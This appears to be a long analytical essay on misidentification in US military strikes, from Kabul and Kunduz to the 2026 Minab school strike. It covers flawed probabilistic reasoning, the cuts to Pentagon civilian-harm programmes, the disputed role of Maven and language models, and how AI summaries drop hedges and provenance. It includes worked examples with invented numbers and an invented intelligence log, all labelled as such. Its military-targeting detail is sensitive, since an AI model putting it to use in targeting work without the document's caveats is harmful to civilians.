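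One might expect eight hours of watching to correct a mistake like that. A calculation with invented numbers shows how watching can make it worse. Suppose that the troops begin with a 10% chance that a driver is a bomber. Once an hour they see him do something that a bomber and an ordinary driver are equally likely to do, such as stopping at a building or picking up a passenger. Each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so after eight hours the probability should still be 10%. But suppose the troops ask only whether each act is consistent with his being a bomber, and count it as slight support, with a ratio of 1.5. Then

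> odds after eight hours = 1/9 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 2.8

and the probability has risen to about 74%. The troops are now fairly confident, and they have learned nothing about him.

The error comes from never estimating how often an innocent person would do the same thing. Said's main recommendation, which addresses this, was to place a red team with the strike team to question its conclusions. A red team member could ask at every stop what an aid worker's day would look like on the same screen, but someone who sees only the same video can't supply missing facts.

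Another person watching the video might also have helped. It showed a child in the compound two minutes before launch, but those watching "100% did not pick up on the child," Said told reporters, according to CBS News. The child's presence bore mainly on the danger to bystanders, since Ahmadi would have been the wrong man even if the compound had been empty.

Military leaders disagreed about how much time pressure mattered. McKenzie had said that the strike was not rushed, but Said concluded that the timeline made careful intelligence analysis difficult. Both could be right, since troops can follow a car all day and still have only minutes to examine the reason for following it. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises Said for limiting his recommendations to self-defence strikes against imminent threats. The criticism is persuasive,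 because analysts preparing a planned strike can spend months finding evidence that seems to support an early judgement.

### Four kinds of failure

The three strikes suggest four causes of misidentification, which need different remedies.

| Cause | What happens | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost doubt | Someone notices evidence against the identification, but the decision-maker never hears of it | Uruzgan: the two children |
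| Missing context | The watchers lack the local knowledge that would make the behaviour look ordinary | Uruzgan: travellers on a main road |
| Early label kept | People interpret new observations to fit the first judgement | Kabul: eight hours following the wrong car |
| Failed handover | Correct information exists but does not reach the people about to fire | Kunduz: the hospital's coordinates |

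Most strikes combine several of these. The early label of the Uruzgan convoy as hostile probably made signs of children easier to discount. Better cameras would have done little in Uruzgan or Kunduz, because in each case someone on the American side already had the crucial fact.

Additional information also affects the causes differently. More surveillance can reveal context, but it may also strengthen an early label. A second reader of the Uruzgan crew's report could not have detected the omission from the report alone.

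### How often misidentification is the cause

Said called the Kabul strike an honest mistake and found no negligence. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA who has studied civilian casualties for the US military, disagreed and told PBS that he had seen the same patterns repeatedly across thousands of strikes. McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command had denied any systemic problem.

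Lewis's earlier work for the Joint Staff is the main public source on how common misidentification is. His 2013 report for Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, cites the military's 2010 *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* and describes misidentification as "the primary cause" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Lewis adds that misidentification had received less attention than collateral damage, to which the United States had devoted considerable effort.

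This evidence is important but weaker than it sounds as a guide to targeting. Lewis gives no percentage. Reliable casualty figures for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, so the 2010 study had little good data. Many of the cases also had nothing to do with target folders. Lewis's examples are troops shooting a civilian at a checkpoint because he did not respond to warnings, and an airstrike on people digging beside a road. In the first half of 2005, troops in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in confrontations like the one at the checkpoint. A soldier with three seconds to judge an approaching car has no time to read a summary, so a language model would make no difference.

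One finding does transfer to analysis assisted by language models. Operations that foreign troops conducted jointly with Afghan forces tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than operations they conducted alone. Lewis suggests that local forces may be better at telling hostile intent from normal local behaviour. Other differences between the operations might explain the gap, but it is the best public statistical evidence that missing context is a cause of civilian casualties.

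Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, drew on an analysis of several thousand real incidents. They describe a mechanism not involved in the three investigations, in which a drone crew tracking a threatening vehicle briefly loses it, then follows a civilian vehicle by mistake. They also point out that precision weapons don't help with misidentification, because an accurate missile still hits the person it was aimed at, even if that person was misidentified.

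The largest body of case files became public in December 2021, when the *New York Times* published Azmat Khan's review of Pentagon documents on alleged civilian harm. The documents covered 1,311 airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021), and revealed what Khan called "a system of impunity". Khan, as quoted by CAFE, wrote that nobody could determine the full death toll, but it was far higher than the Pentagon had acknowledged.

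Khan attributed the undercount partly to recurring failures of intelligence, decision-making and execution. Each file exists only because somebody alleged harm, so the files are not a random sample of strikes. They can show how mistakes happen but can't be used to estimate the share of all strikes that hit the wrong target.

### How a command assesses a claim of harm

The files look the way they do because of the procedure that produces them. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* sets out the current version. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

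A claim of civilian harm can come from a pilot, a journalist, a charity or a member of the public. Specialist staff first check whether it gives a date, time and specific location, and whether it indicates that people or property may have been harmed and that US forces may have been responsible. If any of this is missing, they are supposed to ask the source for it where practicable. They then search for US operations near that place and time, and if they find none, they may recommend closing the claim. Otherwise, a unit that took no direct part in the strike assesses the claim, using planning data, video, intelligence and outside reports to decide whether US forces "more likely than not" harmed civilians.

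On paper, the final test favours the claimant, because the command should accept a claim unless the evidence against it is stronger than the evidence for it. But a claim can fail before it reaches that test. A survivor may know the neighbourhood but not the coordinates or exact time of the strike, and the command can find a matching operation only if it kept good records. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that Central Command's casualty reviews might contain errors and omissions.

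The definition of a civilian creates a further difficulty, which may be the most serious one in cases of misidentification. The department does not count people as civilians if they lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. If the strike team mistakenly recorded a farmer as a fighter, its records show no civilian harm, and assessors need outside information to overturn the identification.

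The 2025 figures show how much the count of civilian deaths depends on classification. The department counted 153 civilians killed, all in three strikes in Yemen. It listed none in the region where US forces were attacking alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and Pacific. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the total leaves out everyone who died in the boat attacks.

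The department has a reasonable case against relying on outside counts. It argues that charities and journalists can have incomplete or inaccurate information, that some claims are deliberate disinformation, and that outsiders lack access to planning data and intelligence. Commands also accept some claims without visiting the scene, as they did for all three Yemen strikes. But Lewis concluded in 2014 that institutional culture and estimation methods are part of the reason official counts are lower than charities' counts, according to Duck of Minerva (2014). Wes Bryant, a former chief of civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, told ProPublica that every command's first response was "No, we didn't kill civilians."

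Corrections can take years. In 2025 US Africa Command accepted that an airstrike near El Burr, Somalia, had killed a teenager in April 2018. It had already acknowledged the deaths of a woman and a child in the same strike, and it reopened the case because civil society groups supplied new information. In Yemen, 15 other incidents were still open on 1 February 2026, about nine months after the main US campaign there ended.

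### What an unrecorded error does to later judgements

Even when the department accepts a claim, its published account may not be enough to learn from. For each of the Yemen strikes, its annual report gives the date, the place and the numbers of dead and injured, but no cause. The entry for 28 April 2025 in Saada lists 68 dead and appears to refer to the strike that ProPublica describes as hitting a migrant detention centre. The entry doesn't show whether analysts mistook the building for a military site or knew what it was and accepted the risk.

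The older files often have the same limitation. Airwars describes the assessment of a January 2017 strike in Mosul, Iraq, that killed at least 15 civilians. The assessment form was brief and did not recommend a fuller investigation, though it included a survivor's question about how the Americans, with all their technology, could have made such a mistake.

Missing records distort the evidence that analysts use next time. In a version of Lewis's example of people digging beside a road, with invented numbers, forces strike 100 men for digging, of whom 70 were burying bombs and 30 were farmers. If the command later recognises only five of the farmers, its records will show 95 bombers and five mistakes. The true odds that a man struck for digging was a bomber are 70 to 30, or about 2.3, but the recorded odds are 95 to 5, or 19. An analyst who relies on past strikes will treat digging as about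 eight times stronger evidence than it is, and so will any software that learns from the same records.

Further strikes don't fix this problem, because each farmer who is killed and not recognised as a civilian is recorded as another success. Lewis's 2013 paper recommended keeping the methods for tracking casualties ready between wars, so that the next operation could collect data from the start.

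### The cuts since 2025

The Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022 in response to the Kabul strike and the *New York Times* review. One of the plan's 11 objectives was to reduce misidentification and cognitive bias. By October 2024 the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 positions, according to the Stimson Center (2024). A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was meant to help commands and collect lessons.

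The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported that seven objectives were mostly complete in February 2025 and the other four partly complete. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. By July, the inspector general judged all 11 objectives at risk. As of April 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision, but commands had already reassigned staff and the Army had halted its work on the plan.

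The centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The department calls this a reduction of about two thirds, but its figures show a reduction of more than three quarters. At Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, a team of ten was cut to one, and former personnel told ProPublica that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the campaign. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) cites officials who say the centre's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

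Several of the losses affect remedies for the failures in Uruzgan, Kunduz and Kabul. The Army reopened a school for challenge teams, and the school ran its first course in autumn 2023. The Army later stopped paying for instructors, and the Joint Staff has since begun exploring an alternative with the University at Albany. The plan also called for analysts to supply missing context by mapping where civilians live and how they move, but the inspector general found that the commands lacked intelligence products with this information.

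To keep doubts from getting lost, the plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. The Joint Staff copied a set of terms into several manuals. The inspector general objected that manuals only give advice, and that the Joint Staff had not set the confidence level that commanders need for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that nobody had asked it to do that. It may be right about the text of the plan, but commanders still have no binding definition of what an analyst in another headquarters means by "likely".

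The plan's central database would have recorded harm in a standard form and made lessons available to every command. The Army stopped funding it before its planned launch on 1 October 2025. The database was never in use, although news reports tend to describe the Pentagon as having scrapped a working record of civilian deaths. The inspector general described it as on track for launch, but also reported from user testing that it was still unusable and had serious data problems. It is therefore uncertain how well it would have fixed the problem of missing records.

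The Intercept (2026) reported that, on the day of the inspector general's report, the US commander in charge of the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

The Pentagon denies that it is neglecting its legal duties. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote in December 2025 that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan and wanted civilian-harm policy to reflect "the current leadership's priorities". The Joint Staff said it already shares lessons and training material with commands, and that rushing its review process could harm quality. The inspector general considered both answers inadequate, noting that the law requires the appointed official to oversee a working policy. Bryant, who lost his post in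 the cuts, called the inspector general's report a "whitewash".

In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the program. The next month, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had helped to found, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

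### The AI assistant

While the centre was shrinking, it built a prototype AI assistant. The department says the assistant combines AskSage, the Army's enterprise AI platform, with the centre's own guidance, and helps staff analyse data about the civilian environment during operations. The centre and an industry partner also piloted a version inside the Maven Smart System. Turse's headline suggests that AI has begun assessing civilian harm, but the department does not describe the assistant as deciding whether a claim of harm is credible.

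In an exercise called Scarlet Dragon, civil affairs staff used the pilot to validate information about civilians in 97% less time. Three Army corps asked for improved versions. If the tool works, it could bring local context into targeting faster than a staff of nine ever could.

The department has published no accuracy figures from the exercise, such as how often the assistant marked civilian sites correctly or how often staff caught its mistakes. Speed alone is a poor measure of validation, because the purpose is to find errors and skipping the check would also save time.

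AI may eventually be used to assess harm as well. The centre commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses on how to assess harm in a large war with too many strikes to examine one by one. The study recommended using AI to analyse the data and suggested that commands may need to estimate harm across a whole campaign. Such an estimate could give an accurate death toll without recording the errors that led to individual strikes, such as an analyst mistaking a building for a barracks.

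## How an outdated record led to the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. At least one was a Tomahawk, which only the United States uses among the countries in the war, though the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. As at Kunduz, someone on the American side had information that could have stopped the attack. This time the Maven Smart System included a language model, and people have argued since about whether AI was to blame.

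The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October 2026. The public account is based on satellite images, a UN inquiry and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

### A base that became a school

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) form one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New York Times (2026) found that watchtowers near the building were also gone, three entrances had opened to the public, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink. It is unclear exactly when the school opened.

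This information was public. The school had a website and had been online for years, as Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes, and it appeared in Iranian business listings. Boys had classes on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many reports call it a girls' school.

By December 2025 the two parts of the old compound looked quite different. An image that Amnesty International (2026) analysed shows people in front of the school and paintwork renewed since September 2024. Next door, the IRGC had extended its walls and added what were probably two guard posts. A single label identifying the whole compound as a base was now wrong about the school.

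### A record that nobody changed

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still classed the school building as military when it passed its data to Central Command. Officers there created the strike coordinates from that data, people briefed on the Pentagon's inquiry told The New York Times.

The building's record was never likely to be corrected. The DIA gave the IRGC's navy lower priority than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. The main target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years late. A former senior defence official says in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that a building in the database may not be reviewed again until somebody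 considers striking it.

A record like this becomes less reliable every year, even if it was perfect at the start. Suppose that 0.2% of the buildings in a target database pass from military to civilian use each year (an invented figure, since nobody has published a real one). Then

> chance that an entry is still right after *t* years = 0.998^*t*

About 2 in 1,000 entries are wrong after one year, about 20 after ten years, and about 39 after twenty. The entries themselves don't change, so a planner can't tell which are wrong without checking newer information. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data was 10 or 20 years old.

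This kind of failure also predates AI-assisted targeting. In 1999 the CIA gave the US military faulty targeting data based on outdated maps, and an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The planners assumed the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was overstretched.

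### The remark from 2019

The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, writes that an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the target database.

Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), a US senator, complained in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target despite the analyst's concerns. He also asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting such concerns. This matters because an analyst who types a doubt into the nearest tool may reasonably believe they have reported it.

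The imagery behind the target was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence and the separate entrance had appeared by 2016, so the images were probably recent enough to show that the site had changed, and their age can't fully explain the error. Either nobody compared the images with the label, or reviewers mistook the site for a base because they expected to see one.

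The New Arab, drawing on CNN's reporting, describes a separate surveillance tool that detected the changes, but its findings did not reach the database. This may well be another account of the analyst's remark, in which case the military missed one warning about the school rather than two.

### Warnings that commanders bypassed

The software staff use to develop targets also had alerts prompting users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the alerts. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

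An alert about age is weaker evidence than the 2019 remark because it applies to every old entry, and most old entries are presumably still correct. No public figure shows how many Iranian targets carried such an alert. If most did, commanders who heeded every alert would have had to strike far fewer targets on the first day or start later. That would explain the temptation to ignore the alerts, but a list with so many old entries is also the most likely to contain civilian buildings.

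Vetting, the optional check by outside agencies, might have caught the error. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven before it became today's platform, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs.

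### The strike and the dead

The first missile hit the school at about 11:20 a.m. Staff had just told parents that the school was closing because war had begun, and the parents had half an hour or less to fetch their children. A teacher who survived said a second missile struck less than a minute after the first.

Airwars (2026) names at least 157 dead, 123 of them children, none older than 13. In April the prosecutor of Minab county gave a final toll of 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month foetus. Press accounts of the UN inquiry differ by one, with YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) giving at least 156.

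Other Iranian figures are higher. Officials told The New York Times in March that at least 175 people had died. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, according to Reuters (2026). State media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, 182 in total, in the version Cohen cites. The prosecutor's figure and Airwars' deserve more weight because both are based on identifying individual victims. The state media figure may also contain a copying error, since 168 was the earlier total for all the dead, including adults.

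### The unpublished investigation

Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the US military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated US responsibility. The third stage, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. Cohen's sources call this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official said that an independent investigation, run by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace that stage.

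The general submitted a version of the report in April. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). President Trump, who at first blamed Iran, said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." In October Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. Bloomberg's story, as relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), describes the report as nearly finished for months.

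The secrecy harms more than public accountability. Central Command shared what it learned from interviewing the service members involved with only a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran using the same kind of records.

Cooper also testified that the school was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. Human rights groups and news organisations have documented others, according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. Cooper's figure includes only the mistakes he knew about, and his command had by then lost most of its civilian-harm staff, so one in 13,600 is not an error rate for the targeting database.

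### The dispute over AI's part

AI came under suspicion early because Maven was central to the campaign. The New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary finding on 11 March. Investigators had considered whether AI models or data-crunching programs were responsible, but officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed a common kind of human error. Officials said Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

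A week later Albergotti went further, reporting that people were to blame and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A closer look at the satellite images, or an internet search, could have prevented it. The claim about AI is convincing, given how visible the school was online, but an AI able to find the school could have helped only if someone had asked it to check. The claim that people were to blame is weaker, because former military officials were largely explaining how the United States normally handles a fixed target, rather than what happened with this one.

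The story of the 2019 remark, which was public by July, was consistent with the March account. The Decoder's version adds that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, a stronger claim than Defense One's reporting supports. The Decoder does not say the school was among those targets.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarises the finding as the US having "intentionally targeted" the school building, which could be misread as meaning that US forces knew it was a school. The mission concluded that they chose the building but misidentified it, and were reckless about checking what it was, a failure "beyond mere negligence". It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. The mission cited civil society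 groups for the view that poor verification, including outdated intelligence, was the most likely explanation. Anzalone's account of the report does not mention AI.

Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case for its legal conclusion.

Days later, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that it had identified heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one of the failures, along with outdated intelligence, the wrong classification and compressed timelines, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). On 23 October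 David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human probably made the final decision. That is very likely true, but it leaves open what information that person had.

The inquiry's positions on AI in March and September do not necessarily conflict. The military had put the site on target lists before the war, and the site's record already classed it as military. Maven could have recommended the site just by retrieving that record and ranking it. In that case, no AI made the original misidentification, but Maven may have helped turn a dormant entry into a first-day strike. It may also have made the entry look better supported than it was, if officers counted the recommendation as a second source.

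Alternatively, Maven's image recognition might have identified military features at the site, or a language model might have classified the building from old reports. No published account describes either, and none of the accounts above links Claude to this target. Claude could have summarised a document about the site, but that is a guess based on the fact that summarising was one of its uses.

The September accounts should count for more than the March ones on matters of fact, because in March investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information. Both sets come from anonymous officials, and the agencies involved have reasons to blame either the software or each other. Most of the newspapers also rely on people briefed on the same investigation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. The satellite images and the school's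 website are independent evidence that the building had changed. There is no comparable public evidence of what Maven displayed to its users.

### What a language model could have caught

If someone had asked a language model with access to both the official database and the tool containing the 2019 remark whether anything on file contradicted the building's classification, it would very probably have found the remark. Ordinary software could have done part of this by matching coordinates and listing any comment newer than the official entry. The language model's advantage is that it can recognise a conflict between "playground" and "naval facility", although they share no words.

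How much the remark should have changed anyone's mind depends on its wording, which is not public. Take the ten-year-old entry from the earlier example, with a 98% chance of being right. The odds that the building is still military are 49 to 1. If the analyst described a dividing wall and gates open to the street, that description might be 100 times as probable for a building that had become civilian as for one that had not:

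> odds after the remark = 49 × 1/100 = 0.49

The probability falls to about 33%, which is too low to count as reasonable certainty. If the analyst wrote only that there had been some construction, the factor might be 1/2, and the probability would fall only to about 96%. Even then, a planner who saw the remark would have had reason to order a new image.

Without access to the second tool, the model would have repeated the mistake, because an accurate summary of the DIA's record would have described a school as a naval facility. Anyone checking the summary against the record would have found no error. If the model had then used the same record to draft the target brief and answer a planner's question, the old label would have appeared in three documents, worded differently in each.

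A model with access to both databases could still give the wrong answer. By 2026 the files presumably contained several revalidations of the site and one remark casting doubt on it. If the revalidations all relied on the original entry, they amounted to little more than one piece of evidence. A model that counted how often a claim appeared would favor the revalidations, as small models favored a false news story when Metales and colleagues gave them reprints of it. A developer might also sensibly instruct the model to prefer the official database to informal comments, and the model would then discard the remark, the one useful line in the files.

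A web search might have been the simplest way to catch the outdated record. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated check against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Minab would have been an easy case for such a check, but a village school with no website would be harder, as would a barracks that an enemy lists as a clinic. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

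Whatever the method, a person still has to act on the result, and commanders had already bypassed alerts about the age of their data. An alert quoting the 2019 remark would probably have been harder to dismiss than one that only flagged a record as old.

### Why a building differs from a person

The Minab error was unusually easy to catch because the target could not move. The military had about a decade to notice the fence, while analysts following a car may have a few hours to catch a mistake.

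The evidence was also better than what the troops had in Kabul, where most of Zemari Ahmadi's movements were as consistent with an aid worker as with a bomber. A wall separating a building from the neighbouring base, with public gates on the other side, is much more likely if the building is civilian than if it is military. The painted sports field is weaker evidence than it seems, since bases have those too. One recent image of the school, examined by someone who had not seen the old label, could have been stronger evidence than all the hours of video from Kabul.

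The last check before firing is less likely to catch a mistake when the target is a building than when it is a person. Troops following a man have to keep confirming that the figure on the screen is still him, and they may see something that doesn't fit the intelligence. A planner who checks a building's coordinates confirms only that the missile will hit the building in the target folder. The missiles at Minab appear to have hit exactly the place the planners chose, whereas the crew at Kunduz attacked the wrong place. A cruise missile also has no crew on board who could notice children in the yard.

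According to Albergotti, the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed ones already identified. That priority is understandable because moving targets are harder, but it left the old lists to human reviewers. It also limits the lessons of Minab for strikes on people. When a person's identity is in doubt, there may be no forgotten remark in another database, and a model would have only the same ambiguous movements to reinterpret.

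## What summarising does to evidence

At Minab the stored record was wrong, so even a perfect summary would have repeated the mistake. Summarising can also make a correct record misleading. Commanders rarely see a whole target folder, so they judge from what the summary includes, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### How a model condenses reports

A language model receives the reports and an instruction as one long text. It writes the summary a word, or part of a word, at a time, based on that text and what it has already written. This process doesn't require the model to list the facts first, decide which ones bear on the question, or keep track of which report a sentence came from, though developers can add such steps. If the reports are too long for the model to read at once, the software may have it summarise them in batches and then summarise the summaries. The model can therefore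 rewrite a fact two or three times before a person reads it.

Summarising 40 pages in a paragraph removes about 99% of the words, so the summary's quality depends on which 1% is kept. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact numbers, edge cases and exceptions are lost first, because compression favours broad patterns. In a targeting file, a lost exception may be the evidence that clears someone.

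### One log through two summaries

The following log is invented. An army suspects that the man living at House 9 stores weapons for an armed group.

| Entry | Date | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Drone | White pickup leaves House 9 with one man and two smaller figures, possibly children. Returns without them. |
| 2 | 4 March | Informant | A neighbour says the man at House 9 may be storing things for the group. |
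| 3 | 5 March | Partner service | Occupant of House 9 may be storing equipment for the group. Source note: same informant as entry 2. |
| 4 | 7 March | Drone | A white pickup, possibly the one from House 9, stops at a building the group left last year. |
| 5 | 9 March | Intercept | Unknown caller: "He'll bring the pipes on Thursday." Translator: water pipes or launch tubes. |
| 6 | 12 March | Drone | Pickup from House 9 takes long objects to a field. Three men lay them in a trench. |
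| 7 | 13 March | Drone | Water running along the trench. |

A first summary might read:

> Two sources report that the occupant of House 9 may be storing equipment for the group. On 7 March his white pickup stopped at a building the group uses. An intercepted caller said he would bring pipes, possibly launch tubes, on Thursday. On 12 March the pickup took long objects to a field, where three men laid them in a trench.

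Someone then condenses this for a target brief:

> House 9 is a weapons store for the group, according to multiple sources. The occupant regularly moves launch tubes by pickup and buries them in fields.

| In the log | First summary | Second summary | Damage | Effect on the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One informant, reported twice | "Two sources" | "Multiple sources" | Lost provenance | Towards a target |
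| "Possibly" the pickup from House 9 | "His white pickup" | Left out | Two vehicles merged | Towards a target |
| A building the group left last year | "A building the group uses" | Left out | Lost date | Towards a target |
| Water pipes or launch tubes | "Possibly launch tubes" | "Launch tubes" | Omission, then a dropped hedge | Towards a target |
| May be storing equipment | Kept | "Is a weapons store" | Dropped hedge and invention, since no entry reports weapons at the house | Towards a target |
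| One trip to one field | Kept | "Regularly", "fields" | Overgeneralisation | Towards a target |
| Water in the trench | Left out | Left out | Omission | Strongly towards a target |
| Two smaller figures, possibly children | Left out | Left out | Omission | Little effect on identity, but hides a danger to bystanders |

The second summary looks worse, but most of the harm is done in the first, whose sentences all sound careful. Suppose the army begins with a 10% chance that the house is a weapons store. A careful reader of the log might give the informant's "may" a likelihood ratio of 3, the repeat of it 1, and the doubtful stop at an abandoned building 1.5. Pipes that end up carrying water in a trench get 1/5. Then

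> odds from the log = 1/9 × 3 × 1 × 1.5 × 1/5 = 0.1

or about 9%, almost where the army started. An equally careful reader of the first summary would count 3 for each of the "two sources", 3 for a visit to a building in use, and perhaps 4 for long objects that might be launch tubes:

> odds from the first summary = 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 12

or about 92%. These ratios are invented too, but both readers reason correctly from what they were given.

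Nearly every change strengthens the case against the target. Turning "may be" into "is" strengthens any claim, and a file that an army opened on suspicion consists mostly of incriminating claims. In a file about a clinic, the same kind of change would turn "probably still a clinic" into "a clinic", which protects the building and could hide a real military use.

### Omissions and inventions

Medicine has the best measurements, because clinics already use AI tools to draft notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham et al., 2026) cites three audits of AI-drafted notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Omission is also the most common failure in summaries of patient records, according to *OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026).

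Invented details may be rarer in this kind of work, but some are alarming. Fox and colleagues ran three commercial note-taking products on the same 142 consultations. Two of the products recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations, presenting the patient's own account as something the clinician had observed. The equivalent in targeting would be a summary that reports a neighbour's story about armed men as a sighting by a drone.

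The most common type of error seems to depend on the task. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and the main failure was unsupported claims. One plausible reason is that models tend to add material when explaining a trial to an outsider and omit it when condensing a conversation. The writer of a target brief does both, shortening a folder and explaining why the object is a target.

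### Lost doubt

A commander's legal duty in case of doubt depends on words such as "possibly" reaching them. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked 9,184 statements in 1,200 hospital documents by how certain the writer was. They then had three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) summarise the documents for a clinician taking over the patient's care.

The summaries mentioned 50–55% of the marked conditions. Of those, 43–46% kept their original level of certainty, 38–42% became definite statements, and only about 2% became more tentative. So fewer than a quarter of all marked conditions came through with their certainty intact. When the prompt told the models to preserve uncertain statements, this share rose to 33–42%.

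These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. A handover summary is supposed to leave things out, and about a third of the marked statements were firm denials such as "no evidence of" rather than hedges. Software extracted the statements, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. The models were also small or about a year old. But the summaries hardened roughly 20 statements for each one they softened, an imbalance too large for these limitations to explain.

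When Du and colleagues showed Gemini single statements and asked how certain each one was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. Gemini could usually recognise doubt but still left it out when it had to write something short, which suggests that a separate check for lost hedges could recover some of them.

Summarising may remove more expressions of doubt from intercepted calls than from written reports, because people on the phone hedge conversationally. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared hedges in transcripts of Japanese videos before and after compression. Conversational hedges became rarer, while formal ones became slightly more frequent.

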